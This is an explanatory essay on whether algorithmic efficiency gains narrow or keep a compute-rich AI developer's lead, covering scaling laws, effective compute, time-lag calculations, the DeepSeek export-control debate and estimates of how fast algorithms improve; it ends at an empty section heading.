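# Do algorithmic efficiency gains shrink or preserve a compute leader's advantage in AI?

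## What are algorithmic efficiency gains, and whom could they help?

Algorithmic efficiency in AI is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It rises when researchers find better ways of designing or training a model. A gain of 3x lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the computation. Computation is expensive, and a few companies own or rent far more of it than everyone else, so these gains can affect who leads in AI and by how much. A company with fewer chips can use a better method to match what a richer rival did a year earlier, but the rival can use the same method on more chips. Which effect is stronger may depend on the conditions, and it determines whether the developer or country with the most computation (the leader) keeps its advantage over one with less (a follower).

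### Compute and what developers do with it

People in the field call this computation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. GPT-3, a 2020 model from the American company OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

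Developers use compute to train the models they release, to run experiments that help them decide what is worth training, and to run finished models for users, which is called inference. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $2 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate relies on documents that investors saw in September of that year, when the last quarter was still a projection, and on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time.

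"Training" in those accounts covers more than the runs that produced released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that those final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on training and research compute. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The differences between these shares mean little, because the sample is three companies and the margins of error are wide. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if its Hailuo models are excluded. But all three companies spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower that can learn from the leader which ideas work may therefore save on experiments as well as on the final run.

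### Why more compute gives better models

The usual measure of a language model in training is its loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss falls as compute rises, and it does so regularly enough that researchers fit a curve to it, called a scaling law. In the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives it, the law is

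L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly extra compute pays off. The law is an empirical fit over a limited range, and different experiments yield different slopes.

For language models α is small. Kaplan and colleagues found a value of about 0.05 across eight orders of magnitude of compute, using a version of the law without the floor. At that value, twice the compute lowers the loss by about 3%, ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. They noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. A developer with modest compute is therefore not hopelessly behind on loss. But anyone who wants a large improvement from compute alone needs many times more of it, which makes a better method very valuable to them.

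### An example: how large a model, how much text

A developer with a fixed compute budget must divide it between a larger model and more text, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the large models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

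Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this division by training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their three methods was to fit the losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because natural text is not fully predictable. The N term is the loss added because the model is too small, and the D term is the loss added because it was trained on too little text. If N grows while D stays fixed, the D term soon makes up most of the loss above E, and adding parameters helps very little. All three methods found that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as much of each.

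They then tested the prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks. It reached 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, an improvement of more than 7% on Gopher. The gain required no new chip or extra compute. Chinchilla also costs much less to run because it is a quarter of Gopher's size.

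A developer could use an algorithmic efficiency gain to train a better model with the same compute, or an equally good model with less compute. Researchers describe both effects with the term "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. After a 3x gain, a training run using compute C performs as well as a run using 3C would have before.

The size of an efficiency gain depends on what one measures. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, and it competes with AdamW, for years the standard choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, reports a claimed gain of about 2x for Muon, meaning that it reaches the same loss in roughly half the training steps. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared the two optimizers on small models and a single chip. Muon won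 all 20 paired comparisons when both optimizers used the same amount of data. When both had the same training time, AdamW did better on both language models, by 3% and 7%, because Muon's more elaborate update took over half of the training time, against about 9% for AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues warn that the timing result need not hold for large models or better-tuned software. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters. Halving the steps does not necessarily halve the compute, and published gains often refer to one when readers have the other in mind.

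### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Training also gets cheaper because chips provide more compute per dollar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. Training a program to label 93% of the pictures correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over those four years, the compute that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which is a fourfold gain. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months, which is a gain of about 40-fold. Together these gains would cut the price about 160-fold, close to the actual 200-fold fall, and most of the reduction comes from the algorithms.

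Language models show a similar pace. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, examined over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a set performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14, which is faster than hardware improved. Even so, developers got more of their total improvement over those years from using more compute than from using it better. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that for runs of around 10^16 FLOP, tiny by present standards, algorithmic progress could be only 20x, less than the progress in hardware.

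Cheaper chips and better algorithms both lower the cost of AI, but they reach followers differently. A developer has to buy or rent chips, and may face a shortage or an export ban, but anyone who learns an algorithm can apply it to the chips they already have. When compute is measured in FLOP, lower chip prices show up as more compute, and only better methods show up as higher algorithmic efficiency.

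### Two effects of one improvement

The argument that a shared efficiency gain has opposing effects comes from work on data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked whether methods that learn from less data would erode the position of the companies that have the most. They wrote a system's performance with an amount of data d as f(d), and assumed that more data always helps, with diminishing returns beyond some point. A more efficient method can multiply every company's effective data by a factor a greater than 1, so that performance becomes f(a·d). It can also add a fixed amount c, giving f(d + c), as when every company gets the same extra stock of simulated examples. Adding c favours companies with little data, because c is a large share of their total, while multiplying by a keeps the ratios between companies' effective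 data the same.

Tucker and colleagues identified two effects of algorithmic efficiency gains. The access effect is that reaching any given level of performance takes less data, so more companies can reach it. The performance effect is that any given amount of data yields higher performance, for rich and poor companies alike. They concluded that the expected levelling was only one of the effects. If all companies have the same algorithms, and more data always means higher performance, a shared gain cannot change their order, and in a market where only the top performer makes money, it changes nothing. The larger company may even profit more from the same improvement. For example, a system that raises user engagement by 5% brings in more money for a company with more users.

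Pilz and colleagues carried this reasoning over from data to compute. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2023, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published the final version, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in April 2025. The model is a chain of two steps. A developer invests i dollars, and the price and quality of hardware turn this into a compute budget b:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency turns the budget into performance p:

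p = f_a(b)

Combining these functions gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), which they shorten to f_c(i) and call compute investment efficiency. Chips and algorithms both improve with time, so the same i gives a higher p each year, and the whole curve of performance against investment shifts. The access effect is the horizontal shift, which means a given level of performance costs less. The performance effect is the vertical shift, which means a given investment yields more performance. If performance always rises with investment, any improvement brings both effects.

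To show how efficiency gains affect different developers, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large compute investor who tries to push the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. A model gains "Capability X" when its performance passes a certain level. They give no numbers for this scenario, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose the three have budgets of 300, 30 and 3 units, efficiency rises tenfold in each period, Capability X takes 1,000 units of effective compute, and a more demanding Capability Y takes 10,000.

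| Period | Large investor | Secondary actor | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| 1 | 3,000 (X) | 300 | 30 |
| 2 | 30,000 (X, Y) | 3,000 (X) | 300 |
| 3 | 300,000 (X, Y) | 30,000 (X, Y) | 3,000 (X) |

Everyone eventually reaches X, including the individual, whose budget never grows. But by the time the secondary actor has X, the large investor has Y. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account of the same work, present the sequence this way because they are concerned with capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They think the largest developers will usually reach these capabilities first, and governments will then have a limited time to prepare before many others can train models that have them too.

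Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors can keep their performance advantage while capabilities spread. That these investors stay ahead follows almost directly from the premises, because if performance always rises with compute and everyone has the same methods, whoever has more compute has the better AI model. But Pilz and colleagues describe their curves as conceptual and make no claim about slopes, so their model leaves open how large the advantage is and whether it grows or shrinks as efficiency improves. It also measures performance by a technical quantity such as loss, and what an AI model can do in practice may change abruptly where the loss changes smoothly.

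### What the model takes for granted

Four assumptions hold the argument up, and the sections that follow relax them one by one.

Holding each developer's budget constant is a simplification, because the largest budgets have grown fastest. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The supply of chips is growing for others as well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. Pilz and colleagues expected rising investment to widen the lead.

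In the model, all developers have equal access to new techniques, so it doesn't cover companies that keep their methods secret or followers who invent something the leader lacks.

There is no ceiling on performance. If there is one, the leader's gains dwindle as it gets close, while followers go on improving.

The table assumes that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. In reality, a small company can pay to use a stronger model over the internet, or download one whose parameters its developer has published, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. The individual in the table would then have Capability X as soon as someone who had it released it, without waiting for period 3.

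## If everyone gets the same gain, does the lead change?

Pilz and colleagues left open the size of the larger investor's lead, which a little algebra can determine. Let a developer's effective compute be E = A·C, where C is its compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Suppose every developer has the same A, which rises over time.

If everyone gets the same efficiency gain, whether the lead changes depends on the measure. The leader's effective compute stays the same multiple of the follower's. The gap in their models' capabilities also stays the same if capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. But if efficiency starts to improve faster, the follower needs less time to reach the leader's present level.

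### The ratio of effective compute

Give the leader compute C_L and the follower compute C_F. Dividing the leader's effective compute by the follower's gives

E_L / E_F = (A·C_L) / (A·C_F) = C_L / C_F = ρ

If everyone gets the same efficiency gain, the leader's relative advantage doesn't change, however large the gain. In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim calculate that the compute needed for the same performance fell 262,000-fold over 12 years, based on a trend of halving every eight months. If a follower had a tenth of the leader's compute at the start of those 12 years and still has a tenth at the end, its effective compute is also still a tenth of the leader's, because both grew by the same factor from efficiency.

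The ratio between the leader's compute and a rival's stays the same only if the gain multiplies both by the same number. Tucker and colleagues also consider a gain that adds a fixed amount to each. Budgets of 300 and 30 units might then each grow by 100, and the ratio would fall from 10 to about 3.

The developers also need to have the same algorithms. Heim and Huang quote Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as estimating that his company needed four times the computing power to get the same results. He attributed a factor of two to weaker data efficiency. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a quarter of its efficiency has a fortieth of the leader's effective compute, so ρ alone would understate the lead.

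### The gap in capability

A ratio of effective compute says little about how much better one model is than another. For that, one needs to know how capability responds to effective compute. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, offered round numbers. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI developer. He supposed that a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so capability p is a logarithmic function of effective compute:

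p = p₀ + k·log₁₀(E)

In this example k is 20 points. The gap between leader and follower is

p_L − p_F = k·log₁₀(A·C_L) − k·log₁₀(A·C_F) = k·log₁₀(ρ)

and efficiency cancels again.

Amodei then supposed that someone finds a method that doubles efficiency, which cuts the cost of solving 40% of the tasks to $5 million and the cost of solving 60% to $50 million. If we instead hold budgets fixed, the developer with $10 million goes from 40% to about 46%, and the developer with $100 million goes from 60% to about 66%. A tenfold gain would take them to 60% and 80%. The smaller developer would then match the larger one's starting level but still be 20 points behind.

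Others in the industry also use the logarithm as a working assumption. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. Neither he nor Amodei meant this as an exact law. Amodei called his scaling numbers a crude average that ignores a lot of detail, and the straight line must eventually bend because the share of tasks solved can't exceed 100%.

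The gap is also constant only on this scale. Amodei suggested that spending ten times more may make the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's. Altman went further and claimed that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows super-exponentially. If he is right, a leader who keeps a steady 20-point gap earns more from it every year. But Altman gave no data for this, and his company stands to benefit if investors believe it.

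### The time lag

Suppose the effective compute of both developers grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower has 1/ρ of what the leader has. After τ years, the follower has g^τ/ρ of the leader's present amount. It reaches that amount when g^τ = ρ, which gives

τ = ln ρ / ln g

If both budgets are constant, g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 2.1 years behind when efficiency triples every year, because ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1. The lag falls to one year at 10x a year and 6.7 months at 60x a year, though the leader still has ten times the compute.

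| Yearly growth of effective compute (g) | Lag if the follower has half the leader's compute | Lag if it has a tenth | Lag if it has a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 12x | 3.3 months | 11 months | 1.9 years |
| 60x | 2.0 months | 6.7 months | 1.1 years |

The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is only twice as far behind as one with a tenth. The lag also depends on the rate of progress, and published estimates of that rate differ. Amodei cited 1.68x a year from his team's work in 2020, which covered algorithms only, and guessed that the total with hardware and other efficiencies was now about 4x a year. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's money, the lag is about 4.4 years at the first rate and about 1.7 years at the second.

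In practice both sides also buy more chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the idea of effective compute to the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete. The time horizon's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms, multiplied by a number for how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Because the growth rates add, the yearly growth factors multiply. If both developers expand their compute 4x a year while efficiency improves 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year, and a follower with a tenth of the compute is about 11 months behind. With the same efficiency gains but constant compute budgets, the lag was 25 months.

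Conversely, if a worldwide chip shortage stopped both developers from expanding their compute while efficiency kept improving 3x a year, the follower's lag would go back up from 11 months to 25, even though the shortage hit both equally.

When the leader's and follower's effective compute grow at different rates, the lag between them can be measured in two ways. Suppose the leader's grows 12x a year, the follower's grows 6x, and the follower now has a tenth as much as the leader. The leader was at the follower's current level 11 months ago, and the follower needs about 15 months to reach the leader's current level. The backward-looking lag uses the leader's growth rate, and the forward-looking lag uses the follower's. The economist Pavle Sicherl (1987) made this distinction for comparisons of wages and incomes in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*. The figures here use the follower's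 growth rate unless otherwise noted, since the question is usually when the follower will get something the leader already has.

A lag of 11 months does not mean that the follower draws level in 11 months. By then the leader has moved on, and if both grow at the same rate the follower never draws level. To do so it must grow faster, and Sicherl's formula for the time this takes is

ln ρ / (ln g_F − ln g_L)

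where g_F and g_L are the yearly growth factors of the follower and the leader. If the follower's effective compute grows 15x a year and the leader's 12x, a tenfold ratio takes about ten years to close.

In the simple model, if the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in a time equal to the lag, because the follower's progress doesn't depend on what the leader does. The two can differ, however. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on agreements between rival countries to pause AI development, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At the outset, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the follower catches up. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

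Gan then supposes that both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing capacity. The capability gap stays the same, but the time a cheating follower would need to close it falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. In this example, a government could keep the gap constant and still lose more than half of the time it has to respond. The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and got the 81% by fitting the model to them.

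### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about the lead

These measures moved in opposite directions in Sicherl's data on the inflation-adjusted hourly earnings of men and women in Finnish manufacturing, which cover 1958 to 1981. Men earned 43% more than women in 1969, 37% more in 1976 and 31% more in 1981, so the ratio moved steadily closer to equality.

The time lag between women's and men's wages shortened while wages for both sexes were rising by more than 5% a year, and lengthened after 1976, when men's wages stopped growing. In 1969 women earned what men had earned in 1958, a lag of 11 years. By 1976 they had reached the men's wage of 1969, a lag of seven years. In 1981 they earned what men had earned in 1970, so the lag was 11 years again. The absolute difference in wages nearly doubled between 1958 and 1976 and then shrank somewhat.

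Sicherl also worked out that when both groups' wages grow at the same rate, raising that rate leaves the ratio between them unchanged, increases the difference in money, and shortens the time lag. A shared efficiency gain is the same case, with effective compute in place of wages.

Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute, both budgets are constant, and efficiency gains speed up from 3x to 10x a year for everyone. The leader still has ten times the effective compute and would still be 20 points ahead on Amodei's scale, but its lead in time shrinks by about half, from 25 months to 12. Two analysts with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the lead has changed, and both be correct. Stating their units would resolve the disagreement.

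The right measure of a lead depends on the purpose. A government preparing for the spread of a dangerous capability needs to know the time lag, while a company competing with the leader needs to know the capability gap when customers choose a model. A change in the rate of progress can therefore matter a lot to the government and hardly at all to the company.

### The argument in early 2025

DeepSeek drew wide attention to this disagreement. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained V3, a model at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, for $5.6 million, counting only the final training run. In January 2025 it released R1, which works through problems step by step. Many people concluded that American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China had failed.

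Heim and Huang, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk at the end of January, answered this question using the two effects from the model Heim had developed with Pilz and Brown. They wrote that the gains letting a smaller company reach a given capability "will probably also allow other companies to build more powerful systems" on larger clusters of chips. They were glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips and not on 200,000 of its newest ones. A week later, Lin and Heim made the same argument for RAND. They argued that more efficient methods make having more compute matter more, because compute determines how far a developer can scale up an efficiency gain. Heim co-wrote both pieces and helped develop the original model, so the three should count as one argument, not as independent confirmations.

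Some versions claimed more than the model supports. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, published in the same weeks, held that DeepSeek's advances made compute more important. A shared gain alone doesn't have this effect. On Amodei's scale, ten times the compute is worth 20 points both before and after the gain, so compute is exactly as important as it was. It would become more important if each further step in capability were worth more than the one before, as Altman claimed. Just Security's article gave a separate reason, that models like R1 give better answers when they use more compute on each question.

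Other commentators stressed how far the follower had come. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described R1 as a high-performance model built at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs, "contrary to what export controls promised", and as a challenge to the American edge. *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, drew the lesson that cutting-edge AI no longer depends exclusively on massive computing resources and advanced chips. Gregory Allen told the US House science committee that many commentators in both countries took DeepSeek's efficiency as evidence that the controls had failed.

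Much of this is compatible with what Heim and his co-authors wrote, because the access effect eventually lets a company with few chips match what once took many. Heim and Huang expected capabilities to spread whatever governments did, and thought that models might be less of a strategic moat than people assumed. Amodei, who also defended the controls, judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. If costs fall 4x a year, as he guessed, that lag corresponds to a factor of two or three in spending.

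The purpose of the export controls remained in dispute. If they were meant to keep Chinese developers from ever reaching the level of GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 shows that they failed. If they were meant to keep the ratio of American to Chinese compute as high as possible, a single cheap model is almost no evidence of whether they worked, and one would have to count chips. RAND's commentary takes the second view, describing the controls as constraints that accumulate over time.

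The defence also depends on American companies being able to use the same methods. Amodei expected them to apply any DeepSeek innovation they had not already found, which is plausible because DeepSeek had published its methods in detail. But Lin and Heim conceded that the American advantage in algorithms had "weakened for now". If so, A was not the same for both sides. If a leader with ten times the compute and twice the algorithmic efficiency loses its efficiency advantage, its lead in effective compute drops from 20x to 10x, even if it keeps all its chips.

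## How fast does a past capability get cheaper, and does the frontier gain as much?

The follower's time lag depends on how fast effective compute grows, and efficiency is the hardest part of that growth to measure. Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from under 3x to 60x a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measured different things. Most measured how fast it falls after someone has reached the capability. The leader's progress depends on a different rate, how fast its largest training runs improve in what they achieve per unit of compute, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

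### Estimates from loss and from benchmarks

The best-known estimate is about 3x a year, based on a 2024 finding by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range of 2x to 6x. Ho and colleagues measured performance by loss, so their estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Loss on ordinary text does not capture the resulting gains.

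Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. To compare models across several years, they combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, assuming that

score = σ(α·(C − D))

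Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply the score rises with C, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They then related capability to training compute F:

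C = k·ln F + b

This is the logarithmic relation that Amodei assumed, with b standing for the contribution of better methods. To find k, the researchers compared models within three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each with four models that differ in compute but not in method. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

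The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on k. The smaller k is, the less of the improvement is attributed to extra compute and the more to better methods. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives only about 3x. That figure is probably too low, because compute and methods improved together and the calculation attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

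### Scher's estimate of 16x to 60x

Later in December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He used Epoch AI's training compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 and each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

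He then picked a score, such as 20 points, and found the first model in his data to reach it, GPT-4 in March 2023. He went through later models in order of release, keeping each one that reached 20 points with less compute than any earlier model that had. Seven more models did so by July 2025. In a straight-line fit to these eight models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the compute needed falls by a factor of 8.6 a year.

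Scher repeated this at every fifth point of the index and got very different slopes. The compute needed fell 210x a year at 25 points, 17x at 30, 26x at 35, 16x at 40 and about 30,000x at 45. The median slope is 16x a year. His average, weighted by how reliable he judged each slope to be, is 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Without the 45-point slope, the weighted average would be about 25x. His best guess for the following year was 20x, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2x and 200x.

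He also checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute, and did better on tests.

### Objections to the estimate

One critic argued in the post's comments that the results depended too much on Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers probably used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to come from a week's progress in training efficiency. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got a weighted average of 44x and a median of 16x. The critic conceded that they did not drive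 the result, but still thought the widely scattered slopes showed that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that the scatter was a reason to doubt any precise number, but that even the lower results were mostly above the 3x he had previously believed.

Another objection is that benchmark questions leak into training data over time, which researchers call contamination, so a later model may have seen the answers. Developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Both raise later models' scores more than they improve performance on other work, which makes Scher's lines too steep.

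Later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Scher counted this as progress like any other, but it shifts some of the compute from training to use, which a count of training compute leaves out. In the Alibaba pair, the newer model needed less training compute but cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer. Reasoning does not explain all of the reduction in training compute, because the two models were about equally capable before any post-training, and the newer one had used only a tenth of the compute.

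Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for tuning by comparing models' capabilities on recent benchmarks that developers report with their capabilities on benchmarks that developers don't report. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance. But with their value of k, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in training compute. If only later models had that advantage, and Scher's index worked the same way, correcting for it would lower a rate of 16x a year over two years to about 11x a year. The test also cannot detect contamination that affects both groups of benchmarks.

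Even the critic thought that 3x was too low for catching up. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025 after training it with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher expected that a year later the least compute used to reach roughly that model's level would be 20x lower, and the critic expected about 13x lower.

### What it costs to run a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the cost to users of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used on the benchmark by the price per token. Among the models that gave the best score for their price, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. On programming tasks it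 fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but that estimate is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

Earlier work by Epoch AI found declines of 10x to 1,000x a year in the price per token, a measure that doesn't account for reasoning models using more tokens.

Some of the fall in price comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Because the parameters are public, any company can host these models, so none can charge much more than its costs. The researchers then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in chips, which left about 3x a year from better algorithms.

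*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three similar halving times: eight months from Ho and colleagues, six from Amodei, and seven and a half from Gundlach and colleagues. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the older figure than three measurements of one quantity would be, because Ho and colleagues measured the compute for pretraining, Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a finished model, and Amodei's figure was a guess that included hardware.

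### Later estimates

Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess for efficiency gains, including post-training, was 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. He thought much of the gain might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. He also reported a criticism of one of his own papers, which assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Relaxing that assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

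Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its publications on the subject, includes no newer estimate of the rate up to September 2026. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four earlier estimates into a central figure of about 2.5x. It left out Scher's estimate and the Rosetta Stone paper's, and it included one of only 1.1x a year, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training. The 2.5x figure is therefore low more because of the choice of sources than because of any new measurement.

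| Source | Models or prices from | What gets cheaper | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Pretraining to a given loss | about 3x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Training to a given capability on a combined scale | about 6x (1–50x) |
| Scher (MIRI) | 2023–2025 | Training to a given index score | 16–60x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Running a model with a given benchmark score | 5–10x, about 3x from algorithms |
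| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Review of earlier work | Training, including post-training | 10x (2–50x) |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates | A given task, mainly in running models | about 2.5x (1.5–7.5x) |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of 3x to 60x a year for efficiency gains when discussing rules that would ban training runs above a certain size. If a dangerous model needs ten times the permitted compute today, such a rule would no longer prevent it from being trained after 25 months at 3x a year, or after less than seven months at 60x.

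### Catch-up efficiency and frontier efficiency

Scher said that he had measured only catch-up progress. Catch-up efficiency is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. The fall can come from better algorithms, from training on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), or from knowing that the capability can be reached and roughly how. Frontier efficiency is the gain in what the largest training runs achieve per unit of compute, and it includes only methods that work without a stronger model to learn from. Distillation can give a smaller model much of a larger one's skill, but it does not help the developer of the largest model go further with the same compute.

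The algebra of the lead changes if these two rates differ. Let the compute needed for an already reached capability fall by a factor of c each year, let the largest runs become f times more efficient each year, and let both developers' compute grow by a factor of h. Suppose the leader reaches a new capability today with compute C. After τ years the same capability takes only C/c^τ, while the follower has C·h^τ/ρ to spend. The follower reaches it when these are equal, which gives

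τ = ln ρ / ln(h·c)

The time lag depends only on catch-up efficiency and the growth of compute, because frontier efficiency does not appear in the formula. Frontier efficiency does affect the size of the leader's lead. Over the τ years of the lag, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of (h·f)^τ, which is the size of that lead.

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, both expand their compute 4x a year, and frontier efficiency grows 3x a year. If catch-up efficiency also grows 3x a year, the follower is 11 months behind and the leader has ten times its effective compute, as in the simple model. If catch-up efficiency grows 20x a year, the follower is 6.3 months behind and the leader has 3.7 times its effective compute. On Amodei's scale, the leader's advantage is then worth about 11 percentage points instead of 20.

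The lead then stays at 3.7x. For a capability that is t years old, the follower's extra methods give it a gain of (c/f)^t, which is 6.7x after a year, 1.6x after three months and nothing on the day the leader first reaches it. A company that is far behind catches up quickly, but its gain shrinks as the company approaches the frontier, where it has no one to copy. This is a simplification, because it assumes the gain grows smoothly from the first day. If the leader keeps a new model private, for instance, the follower cannot train on its outputs and part of the gain starts later.

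### How well the data separate the two

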